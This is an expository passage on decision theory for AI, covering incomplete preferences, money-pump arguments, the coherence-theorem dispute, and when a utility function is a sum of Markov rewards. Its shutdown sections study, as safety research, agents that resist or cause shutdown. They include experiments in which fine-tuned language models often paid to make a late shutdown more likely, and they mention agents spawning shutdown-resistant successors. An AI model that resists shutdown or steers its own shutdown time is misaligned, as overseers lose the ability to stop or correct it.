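So far, the owner has known the probability of each outcome, but in practice she may also be unsure how likely the hose is to burst. Economists model this with acts, which specify a lottery for each possible state of the world, such as "the hose is sound" and "the hose is cracked". If her preferences are complete and satisfy the other usual axioms, one probability distribution over the states and one utility function can represent them. If her preferences are incomplete, the probabilities, the utilities or both may be imprecise.

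Truman Bewley's model keeps one utility function and a set of probability distributions. One act is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. Seidenfeld and colleagues allow utilities to vary as well, so they represent preferences by a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. They assume that strict preference is transitive, that no act is better than itself, and that independence and their version of continuity hold. Two further axioms make the utility of each outcome almost the same in every state.

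Seidenfeld and colleagues start from strict preference, so they need a separate way to tell indifference from incomparability. They count two acts as indifferent only if replacing one with the other in any mixture never changes how that mixture compares with anything else. This extends the idea behind the small-improvement test, because two tied options should compare the same way with every other option.

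Suppose two people have different probabilities and different utilities but agree on how to rank at least one pair of prizes. A theorem shows that no compromise between them is possible, because the only pairs of a probability distribution and a utility function that respect every strict preference they share are the two they started with.

An example by Seidenfeld and colleagues, which Nau also discusses, shows why averaging fails. One person gives a state, say rain, a probability of 0.1 and an intermediate outcome a utility of 0.1. The other gives rain 0.3 and the outcome 0.4. The average probability of rain is 0.2. To find the outcome's utility if it rains, we average the two products, 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.4, to get 0.065, then divide by 0.2 to get 0.325. The same calculation for dry weather gives about 0.23. The average respects their shared preferences, but it makes the value of the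 same outcome depend on the weather.

This is also why the sets of pairs can have gaps and are harder to work with mathematically. Nau avoids part of the problem for finitely many states and outcomes by first allowing utilities to depend on the state. The preferences then have a convex set of representations, so an average of any two members is also a member. Requiring preferences over outcomes to be the same in every state guarantees only that at least one member is a true probability and utility pair. Nau needs a stronger version of that requirement to represent the preferences with such pairs alone.

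Duarte meets a similar difficulty in a quantum setting, where acts lead to effects, the mathematical objects that give the probabilities of measurement results. A family of pairs represents the preferences, and each pair combines ordinary probabilities with a density operator, which describes the state of a quantum system. Even when the preferences as a whole satisfy a condition, some utility functions in the family may not, so Duarte imposes a stronger condition on the functions themselves.

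A different response to disagreement is to accept a ranking when at least one utility function or probability distribution supports it. Applied to the owner's weights, this rule makes X at least as good as Y, because some weights favour X, and makes Y at least as good as the improved X, because other weights favour Y. But no weights above zero for the plant make X at least as good as the improved X. If the plant must have some weight, the rule produces complete preferences that are not transitive. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study this trade-off for sets of probability distributions. They imagine a decision maker with several selves, each with its own set, and combine two tests:

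- At least one self finds that the act does at least as well under all of its distributions.
- Every self finds that the act does at least as well under at least one of its distributions.

Preferences in this model are complete when an act needs to pass only one of the two tests. Requiring it to pass both gives a weak form of transitivity, which prevents reversals between prospects that don't depend on the state. To get both properties, the decision maker averages the relative benefits that the two tests measure.

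Aryal (2025) does not use lotteries and describes the set of all utility functions compatible with an agent's preferences as a geometric cone. When there are finitely many options, this cone has finitely many flat sides, so a computer can work with it using linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

### Maximal and best options

An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no available option is strictly better. When preferences are complete, every maximal option is also best. But if X and Y cannot be compared and are the only methods available, both are maximal and neither is best.

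A finite set always has a maximal option. Suppose we start with any option and keep moving to a strictly better one whenever there is one. By transitivity, we never return to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach one that has no strictly better alternative.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimisation, which requires a best option, from maximisation, which requires only an option that is not worse than any other. Under maximisation, the robot may use either X or Y. Chang disagrees when options are truly incomparable, because she thinks a justified choice needs some positive relation between them, though being on a par would be enough. Broome's discussion suggests the reply that rationality requires people to do what they believe they ought to do, but does not forbid them to choose when they think neither option is better. Critics of maximisation also worry that a series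 of permissible choices could leave an agent worse off.

Some maximal options are not best under any weights. Suppose the robot has a third method, Z, which scores (5, 4). Z is better than X for the carpet and better than Y for the plant, so it is maximal. But Z beats X only if the plant's weight is below 0.4, and beats Y only if it is above 0.6, so no weight makes it best. If the robot could toss a coin between X and Y, its expected scores would be (5.5, 4.5), which are better than Z's on both criteria. Whether Z is permissible therefore depends on whether the robot can randomise.

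Chance creates another puzzle, which Caspar Hare described in 2010. The robot must choose between two plans before someone tosses a coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | (9, 2) | (3, 8) | (6, 5) |
| Plan 2 | (3, 7) | (8, 2) | (5.5, 4.5) |

Whichever way the coin lands, the two plans lead to incomparable results. But Plan 1 has higher expected scores on both criteria. Both plans give an even chance of an X-like or a Y-like result, and each result is slightly better under Plan 1. Hare argued for choosing Plan 1. It also ranks higher under a multi-utility representation, because every utility function in the set gives it a higher expected value.

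### Szpilrajn's theorem and the choice of weights

A designer who wants a single ranking can complete the owner's preferences. In 1930, Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order has a completion, which keeps all its rankings and fills in the rest. The same is true of incomplete preferences that include ties.

For a finite set, we can build a completion one pair at a time. We take two incomparable options and rank the first above the second. By transitivity, every option at least as good as the first must then rank above every option that the second is at least as good as. Because the two options were incomparable, the second wasn't already at least as good as the first, so the new rankings don't contradict any existing ones. We repeat this until no incomparable pairs remain. Infinite sets require a more advanced form of induction, which Seidenfeld and colleagues adapted so that the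 extended preferences also satisfy their other axioms.

We could equally have ranked the second option above the first, so incomplete preferences always have more than one completion. Five complete orderings of X, Y and the improved X keep the improved X above the original, and different weights produce all five:

| Weight on the plant | X | Y | Improved X | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.1 | Y, improved X, X |
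| 5/11 | 4.73 | 5.18 | 5.18 | Y and improved X tie, then X |
| 0.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 | 5.36 | improved X, Y, X |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | improved X, then X and Y tie |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 6.9 | improved X, X, Y |

The only ranking all five rows share is that the improved X is better than X, so that is all the owner's preferences support. In general, the rankings shared by all completions are exactly those in the original preferences. Sometimes a few completions are enough to recover those preferences. For example, if one ordering always puts the plant first and uses the carpet to break ties, and another does the reverse, they agree on how to rank two methods only when one method is at least as good as the other on both criteria.

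Some completions cannot be produced by weighting the scores. For example, an owner who judged each method by its lower score and broke ties by the higher score would rank Z first, then Y, then the improved X, then X. This order keeps all the original rankings, but no weights put Z first.

A survey that forces the owner to choose between every pair can also produce a completion. A single reward for both criteria does too, whereas a vector of rewards could keep the criteria separate. Choosing equal weights is itself a value judgment, because it treats one point of plant health as worth one point of carpet dryness. If the designer measured carpet dryness out of 100 instead of 10, the scores would become (8, 20) for X and (3, 70) for Y. Equal weights would then give X an average of 14 and Y an average of 36.5, although neither the methods nor the owner had changed.

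## Does an agent with incomplete preferences lose out?

An agent that cannot compare two options may choose either, but over several choices this can leave it worse off by its own preferences. The usual demonstration is a money pump, a series of trades in which the agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with something it likes less than what it started with.

### The money pump

Suppose the robot follows the owner's preferences over watering methods. For the plant and the carpet, method X scores (8, 2), the improved X scores (9, 2), and method Y scores (3, 7). The owner finds Y incomparable with both versions of X. Each method needs its own equipment, and the robot starts with the equipment for the improved X.

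1. A trader offers the equipment for Y in exchange. Neither method is better than the other, so the robot may accept, and it does.
2. The trader then offers the equipment for the plain X in exchange for Y. Again neither is better, and the robot accepts.

The robot now has the plain X, although it could have kept the improved X, which is better for the plant and no worse for the carpet. The trader can repeat this with worse and worse versions of X, down to (4, 2). The robot would refuse the next version, (3, 2), because it is worse than Y.

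In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) credits this pump to Ruth Chang (1997). The pump fails if the owner is merely indifferent between Y and the improved X, because she would then prefer Y to the plain X and the robot would refuse the second trade.

The pump relies on a rule that lets the robot, at each choice, take any option that is not worse than another on offer, whatever happened before. This rule also lets the robot refuse either trade, so the loss is possible but not certain. Thornley calls such a pump "non-forcing". If an owner instead preferred the improved X to the plain X, the plain X to Y, and Y to the improved X, her preferences would compel the robot to make every trade, and the trader could charge a small fee each time.

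### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many writers on AI safety have used arguments of this kind to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They say that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. (One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) They then argue that advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies, so they will act like expected-utility maximisers. They often add that such agents would seek power and resist shutdown.

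Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. He goes through the results that people usually cite:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and neither do the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey.
- Dutch book arguments show that a bettor can face a certain loss if her degrees of belief break the rules of probability. They put no constraint on her preferences.
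- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated any transitive preferences as a total order.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) makes a more careful case, with a pump for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the pump for completeness fails, the other three do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Gustafsson also argues about what rationality requires, whereas the AI safety argument depends on a prediction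 about the agents that developers will build.

### Remembering rejected options

Thornley's defence is to give the agent a different decision rule, under which it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent following this rule chooses differently when offered the same trades.

1. The trader offers Y in exchange for the improved X. The robot may accept, and if it does, it has turned down the improved X.
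2. The trader offers the plain X in exchange for Y. The plain X is worse than the improved X, so the robot refuses.

The robot ends with Y, which is not worse than what it started with. It could still have swapped Y for a version of X that scored (9, 3), because that version is better than the improved X it gave up.

The rule never requires the robot to act against the owner's preferences. Suppose it did. Then at the second step, the rule would forbid the plain X and leave only some option V that is worse than the plain X. By transitivity, V would also be worse than the improved X. Every possible result of the first trade would then be worse than keeping the improved X, so a robot that looked ahead would have refused that trade.

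This proof assumes that strict preference is transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices. Thornley argues that if an agent lacks this knowledge or foresight, we can blame its losses on that lack rather than on its preferences.

In its simple form, the rule can forbid every available option when chance is involved. Suppose the robot swaps the improved X for Y, and Y's equipment then breaks. The robot can either take the plain X or accept a ruined morning that scores (0, 0). The rule forbids both because both are worse than the improved X.

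Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this by comparing plans, which specify what the agent will do in every contingency. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now, then discards any that was worse than another of them from an earlier point of view. When Y breaks, the robot takes the plain X because that is a better way to continue than accepting the ruined morning.

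Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it also never accepts one when its preferences leave it free to choose. The results cover three ways of making a series of choices:

- A naive agent picks the best plan at each step and may then reconsider. The rule makes it invulnerable when there is no chance involved. The result extends to chance if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
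- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. The rule makes it invulnerable even without that restriction on chance.
- A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, so it never carries out a plan that was worse from the earlier point of view.

These results assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same over time, that the agent has finitely many plans and that its probabilities are precise.

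### Does the rule complete the preferences?

A robot that keeps Y and refuses the plain X behaves as if it preferred Y to X. Critics worry that after enough such choices the robot would behave like an agent with complete preferences, an effect that Petersen calls "trammelling".

A completion that ranks Y first, then the improved X, then the plain X explains everything the robot did in the trades above. But suppose that on another morning the robot starts with an improved Y, which scores (3, 8), swaps it for the plain X, and then refuses the plain Y. An agent with complete preferences that gave up the improved X for Y must rank Y above the plain X, and one that gave up the improved Y for the plain X must rank the plain X above the plain Y. No completion can rank them both ways, so the robot's preferences are still incomplete.

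This assumes that the robot starts each morning with no list of rejected options. If it kept the list forever, its choices on the first morning would rule out the plain X on every later morning, and it would gradually behave more like an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen argues that an agent that knows its possible future choices keeps its incomplete preferences. At the start it may choose any of several plans, and carrying one out does not show that it preferred that plan. Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to choose either.

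Petersen proves limits on how far the completion can go in agents that meet choices they had not foreseen. No completion occurs unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options sets a permanent upper bound on it.

A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the incompleteness. The objection is right if the owner wants the robot to remain open to both methods all morning, but Petersen's answer is enough if she only wants its original choice to be arbitrary.

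Dependence on the past has some practical drawbacks. The robot needs a memory, and a trader could pump it again each time it restarted with its memory empty. Two robots with the same equipment and offers may also choose differently, so you can't predict what a robot will do without knowing what it has turned down. But the rule doesn't lead to a worse outcome by the owner's preferences, because Y is not worse than the option the robot refuses.

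### Gains from commitment

Petersen was replying to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by committing itself in advance. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences, arguing that a group whose members can each veto a trade need not lose anything, but he came to think that such a group would miss out on gains.

In the earlier household, the owner cares only about the plant and her housemate only about the carpet. Now each of them can veto trades. Over 100 mornings, the robot starts with X on 50 and with Y on the other 50. When it has X, the trader offers Y, and the owner vetoes the trade. When it has Y, the trader offers the improved X, and the housemate vetoes the trade. The average scores are (5.5, 4.5).

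If they agree beforehand to allow both trades, the robot ends with Y on 50 mornings and the improved X on 50, so the averages are (6, 4.5). The owner gains and the housemate loses nothing. If the robot instead started with X on 60 mornings and Y on 40, they could allow the first trade on two-thirds of the mornings it was offered. The robot would still end with Y on 40 mornings, and it would have the improved X instead of the plain X on 40 of the other 60.

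Under the agreement, the household ranks the improved X above Y and Y above the plain X, which completes its preferences over these three methods. According to this argument, agents that can make such commitments will tend to complete their preferences.

But the gain comes from planning ahead, which a household with incomplete preferences can also do. It already prefers the plan of allowing both trades to the plan of refusing both, because allowing both has a higher average on one criterion and the same average on the other. A robot that followed Petersen's rule would therefore not choose to refuse both. With different offers, the useful agreement might rank X above Y instead, so the household has no reason to adopt one ranking for every situation.

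Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger for agents that cannot plan while they trade but whose designer can adjust their preferences beforehand. Completing the preferences may then be the simplest way to collect the gain. The argument also assumes that both members of the household expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no agreement both would accept.

### Incomplete preferences as a design for shutdown

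Thornley proposes giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they do not resist shutdown. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is difficult. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. It is hard for an agent with complete preferences to avoid both. Even if the robot were exactly indifferent between shutting down at nine and shutting down at noon, the chance to water one more plant by noon would break the tie.

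Thornley's solution is to give the agent preferences only between histories of the same length. The robot would prefer watering two plants to watering one if both mornings ended at nine, and likewise if both ended at noon. It would have no preference between a morning that ended at nine and one that ended at noon. Adding more watered plants to the longer morning would not create a preference, so the robot's preferences would be incomplete.

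In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent of Thornley's kind therefore picks a trajectory length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

In practice, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it shuts down, and can usually only make an early or late shutdown more likely. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, his proposal makes the agent neutral. A neutral agent never shifts probability between shutdown times if doing so gives a worse result for some shutdown time and a better one for none.

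An example from *Towards shutdownable agents* (updated October 2026) shows how a neutral agent differs from one that maximises its expected score. An AI system has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, which would give its summary a score of 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, which would give it a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent still declines to use it because it lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late.

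### Training experiments

Ordinary rewards don't produce such preferences, so Thornley and colleagues designed a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). They tested it in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown.

The agent plays the same gridworld many times without remembering earlier runs. For a coin of value c, it receives

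λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the index of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of lengths available and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, stops long runs from earning more just because they contain more coins.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths and the first two runs were short. In the third run, the first factor is 0.9 if the agent chooses the short length again and about 1.11 if it chooses the long one. The factor is larger for the length the agent has chosen less often. The agent cannot remember which lengths it has chosen, so it cannot alternate between them, and its best option is to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward gives each length the same probability and collects as many coins as possible within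 each length.

The researchers measure these two properties separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it is equally likely to choose either of two lengths. Usefulness is the average fraction of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose.

The first experiments used simple agents, each trained in one gridworld for 131,072 runs. These agents learned to be neutral and useful, and they did not need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward. But each agent was tested in the gridworld it was trained in, so it may have learned only how to behave there.

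Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents were also 11% and 17% more useful than the ordinary agents in the new gridworlds. The researchers did not expect this gain and suggest that random choice helped to prevent overfitting.

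They also fine-tuned language models, and in April 2026 reported a neutrality of 0.96. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results. For the October update, they randomised the order and trained four larger models on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a task and asked the model to choose a shutdown time and how well to do the work.

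On new tasks, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward scored between 0.02 and 0.06. The researchers estimated these scores from eight answers per prompt, a method that would give even a fair coin an average of only about 0.90. All the models scored at least 0.99 for usefulness.

A harder test used 500 prompts like the one about the legal summary, in which the model could pay to make a late shutdown more likely. The training prompts contained no such choices. In another 300 prompts, paying raised the expected score only slightly. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model paid.

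| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction, but on the main test all four models still paid in about two-thirds of their answers or more. A neutral agent would never have paid. Learning to choose randomly between fixed lengths transferred only partly to choices that involved chance.

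A general increase in randomness from the training cannot fully explain the result, because it could move a rate of 71% towards 50% but not below it, and Qwen3-14B's rate fell to 44.6%. The models also still acted sensibly in other cases. They influenced the shutdown time in at least 95% of their answers when doing so improved the work at one length and harmed it at neither, and they almost never gave anything up for an earlier shutdown.

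### Objections to the shutdown proposal

Thorstad argues that the proposal makes agents much less useful. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects two coins. A DReST agent presses it half the time and collects only one coin when it doesn't. Both agents get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure counts only the coins available at the chosen length. Adding coins that can be reached only in the longer run can make the loss as large as we like.

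Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins would be a closer measure of usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley answers that outside such gridworlds the agent will face uncertain outcomes, and there it does not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Instead, it acts roughly as if it could not affect when shutdown comes, and works well on that basis. This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, since the neutral agent with the legal summary still gives up 0.4 points of expected score. The researchers have not yet tested how well neutral agents perform overall.

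Thorstad also questions whether we have to accept this drawback. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down would be evidence that carrying on might do harm, and an agent that cared about human preferences would take it into account. But Thornley's proposal is meant as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and these agents may not care about human preferences. The proposal helps only if it is easier to reliably instil a lack of preference between runs of different lengths than to instil good goals. Thornley thinks it is, because the length of a run is easy to observe and the condition is simple, but nobody has tested this yet.

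An agent could also create other agents that resist shutdown. A reply in the discussion below *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that the proposal does not rule this out. It adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prefer to drop continuity in the agent's preferences. In their design, obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over every other task. Such an agent can rank long and short histories and still shut down when told to, but it would give up any amount of useful work to avoid the smallest chance of disobeying.

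### What we can assume about capable agents

Capable agents avoid sure losses, but this does not show that their preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid sure losses if it plans ahead or remembers what it has turned down. If it can do neither, it may lose out, and its designer may have good reason to complete its preferences.

A single choice can't show whether an agent's preferences are incomplete either. When outcomes are certain and there are finitely many options, any maximal option is the best one under some completion of the agent's preferences, so a single choice always fits complete preferences. Showing that the preferences are incomplete requires choices from several starting points, as on the robot's two mornings, or a small-improvement test.

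The DReST experiments suggest that how developers train an agent matters more than any theorem in determining whether its preferences are complete. We may therefore assume complete preferences as a simplification when a single score guided the training, but predicting that the agent will resist shutdown requires evidence about how it ranks long and short histories.

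## When is a utility function a sum of rewards?

We can always write the utility of a history as a sum of rewards for its steps if each reward may depend on everything that came before. Markov rewards, which depend on the current step alone, are enough only if, roughly, what has already happened doesn't change how much the owner of the preferences cares about what happens next.

### Rewarding each change in utility

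Suppose the owner's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Every history h then has a utility u(h), and we can set the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, to 0. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after h as the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If the robot fetches the can, waters the plant and then spills, the utility of the history so far might be 0 after the first step, 10 after the second and 6 after the third. The rewards are the changes in utility, 0, 10 and −4, which add up to 6. The same happens with any history, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so only the last one remains.

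If rewards may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis needs only the four axioms. But Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Suppose watering a plant once raises the utility by 10, and watering it again drowns the roots and lowers the utility by 3. The robot may see the same picture and take the same action both times, so it has to remember what it did earlier to know whether the reward is 10 or −3. If there are ten possibilities for each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, each with its own utility, while a Markov reward needs only ten numbers.

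### Ignoring the past

Under the four axioms alone, the owner might want a slow pour if the robot had fetched the green can and a fast pour if it had fetched the red one, although both cans work equally well and the robot now stands at the same pot. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such preferences with an axiom called memorylessness. Write τ·L for a history τ followed by a lottery L. For every history τ that ends in a state s, and all lotteries L and M over what happens from s onwards,

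τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

They argue that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. This is reasonable for the two cans, but it does not always hold. A state can be enough to predict the future and still leave out something the owner cares about, such as which member of the household the robot helped last.

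If preferences are memoryless, the utility function has a much simpler form. The proof uses the fact that a utility function over lotteries is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

1. Choose any step t. For each lottery L over what could follow it, let v(L) = u(t·L), the utility of taking the step and then facing L.
2. By memorylessness, v ranks these lotteries in the same order as u. Both functions also give each lottery its expected utility.
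3. So v must be a positive affine transformation of u. For some number r(t) and some positive number m(t), every continuation τ satisfies

   u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

4. If nothing follows t, then u(τ) is 0, so r(t) is the utility of the step on its own.

Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

u = r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃.

If every multiplier is 0.9, this is the usual return with a discount factor of 0.9. We can now specify a reward and a multiplier for each step instead of a separate utility for each history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also show that the agent then has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as long as the utilities of endless histories converge.

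A multiplier scales all the rewards that follow it without changing the ranking of the possible continuations. Suppose guests arrive at eleven, and the owner cares twice as much about what happens after that. The step in which they arrive has a multiplier of 2, so a later watering is worth 20 and a later spill −8.

### Discounts that vary from step to step

Pitis had already derived an equation of this form in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Pitis considered preferences over "prospects", each of which combines a starting state with a policy for everything that follows. The most important additional axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The resulting discount can vary with the state and action.

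The discount can even be greater than 1, as it is when the guests arrive. Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) found similar equations but concluded that the discount could never exceed 1. If it did, an agent could repeat the same step endlessly and the utility would grow without limit, contradicting their assumption that utilities are bounded. Pitis replies that endless repetition may be impossible. A chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it makes the same opening move at every turn, and guests who have arrived cannot arrive again until they leave. Pitis therefore requires only that events in the distant future eventually stop making a difference.

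A single fixed discount is a much stronger assumption. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb up. Suppose we use a discount of 0.9 and choose rewards that give the right utilities for the low path and for several ways of jumping down to it. These rewards make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, so they wrongly rank the middle path above the high path. If the three paths are the only states, no other fixed discount below 1 solves the problem.

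### Making every multiplier 1

For utility to be a plain sum of rewards, every multiplier has to be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh guarantee this with a stronger axiom, additivity. For all histories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, all lotteries L and M that start from that state, any other lotteries N and K, and any probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. In other words, if one branch of each gamble begins with the same past, changing that past in both gambles never changes which gamble is better.

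The owner who expects guests violates additivity. In one gamble on a coin toss, the robot waters the plant on heads and does nothing on tails. In a second gamble, these outcomes are reversed. Both gambles have an expected utility of 5. If the guests also arrive first whenever the coin lands heads in either gamble, an event with no utility of its own, the first gamble is worth ½ × 20 = 10, while the second is still worth 5.

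The general proof has the same structure. An even chance of τ or nothing is exactly as good as an even chance of nothing or τ. By additivity, this remains true if we put a step t at the start of the first branch on each side. The utilities then give

½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] = ½r(t) + ½u(τ),

so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not 0. (If every continuation is as good as nothing, the multiplier makes no difference, and we can set it to 1.)

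Under additivity, a better morning followed by a better afternoon is always a better day, but memorylessness does not guarantee this. Suppose one way of spending the morning has a utility of 10 and a multiplier of 0.1, and another has a utility of 8 and a multiplier of 1. If an afternoon with a utility of 5 follows the first, the day's utility is 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.5. If an afternoon with a utility of 3 follows the second, the day's utility is 8 + 1 × 3 = 11.

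Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a chance of termination can replace ordinary discounting, which additivity appears to rule out. If the robot's run has a 10% chance of ending at each step, delaying a reward by one step makes it 10% less likely to arrive. This has the same effect on expected reward as a discount factor of 0.9.

An even stronger axiom covers goals for which only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast freestyle swimming and tennis with gymnastics and diving, where the judges score the whole performance. If the path doesn't matter, the utility of a history from state s to state s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s), for some function φ that gives each state a number. The owner's utilities for the four ways the morning could end (10, 6, 0 and −4) can serve as φ. The robot then gets a reward of 10 when dry soil becomes wet and −10 when it dries out again. This corrects the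 simpler reward that gave 20 for watering the same plant twice, because the total is now 10 − 10 + 10 = 10.

### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness and additivity with one axiom that contains the discount. For each step t, they choose a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. Temporal γ-indifference requires that for all lotteries A and B over histories, the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

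- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

Setting their expected utilities equal and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting step t first therefore shrinks the difference between A and B by a factor of γ(t), whatever A and B are.

If γ(t) is 1, where t is a minute of waiting, the owner must be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of a delayed watering or an immediate spill, and the second gives an even chance of an immediate watering or a delayed spill. The wait is equally likely in both, so being indifferent means she doesn't care which event it delays. If she prefers to have good things early and bad things late, she will choose the second gamble, and γ(t) must be less than 1. If a watering is worth 10, a spill is worth −4 and γ(t) is 0.9, the first gamble is worth ½ ×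 9 − ½ × 4 = 2.5 and the second is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 3.6 = 3.2.

The Markov reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they have a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The function r is a Markov reward, and it is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. To obtain the equation from the axiom, let B be the empty history. Then u(B) is 0 and u(t·B) is the utility of t alone, which we call r(t).

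Temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. Bowling and colleagues also allow γ(t) to be 0, so that a step can end an episode and make everything after it irrelevant. Strict memorylessness doesn't permit this, because the agent would be indifferent between all continuations after the step but not before it.

The preferences determine the discount, so the designer does not have to choose it separately. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds both the rewards and the discounts by comparing very short histories, in which a step happens once or twice. If one watering has a utility of 10 and two have 19, the discount for a watering is 0.9, because 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

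To cover tasks that never end, they count one policy as at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every length beyond some point. Suppose one policy starts with a reward of −100 and then earns 2 per step, while another earns 1 per step from the start. Their totals are equal after 100 steps, and the first policy's total is higher from then on. The first policy, which has the higher long-run average reward, therefore ranks higher, even though both totals grow without limit.

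### A second watering

An owner has a long row of dry plants and a robot that moves to the next plant after each watering. Every watering is worth 10 to her and every spill −4, whatever came before. Two waterings have a utility of 20, and a watering followed by a spill has a utility of 6. Her preferences satisfy all the axioms, with every multiplier equal to 1.

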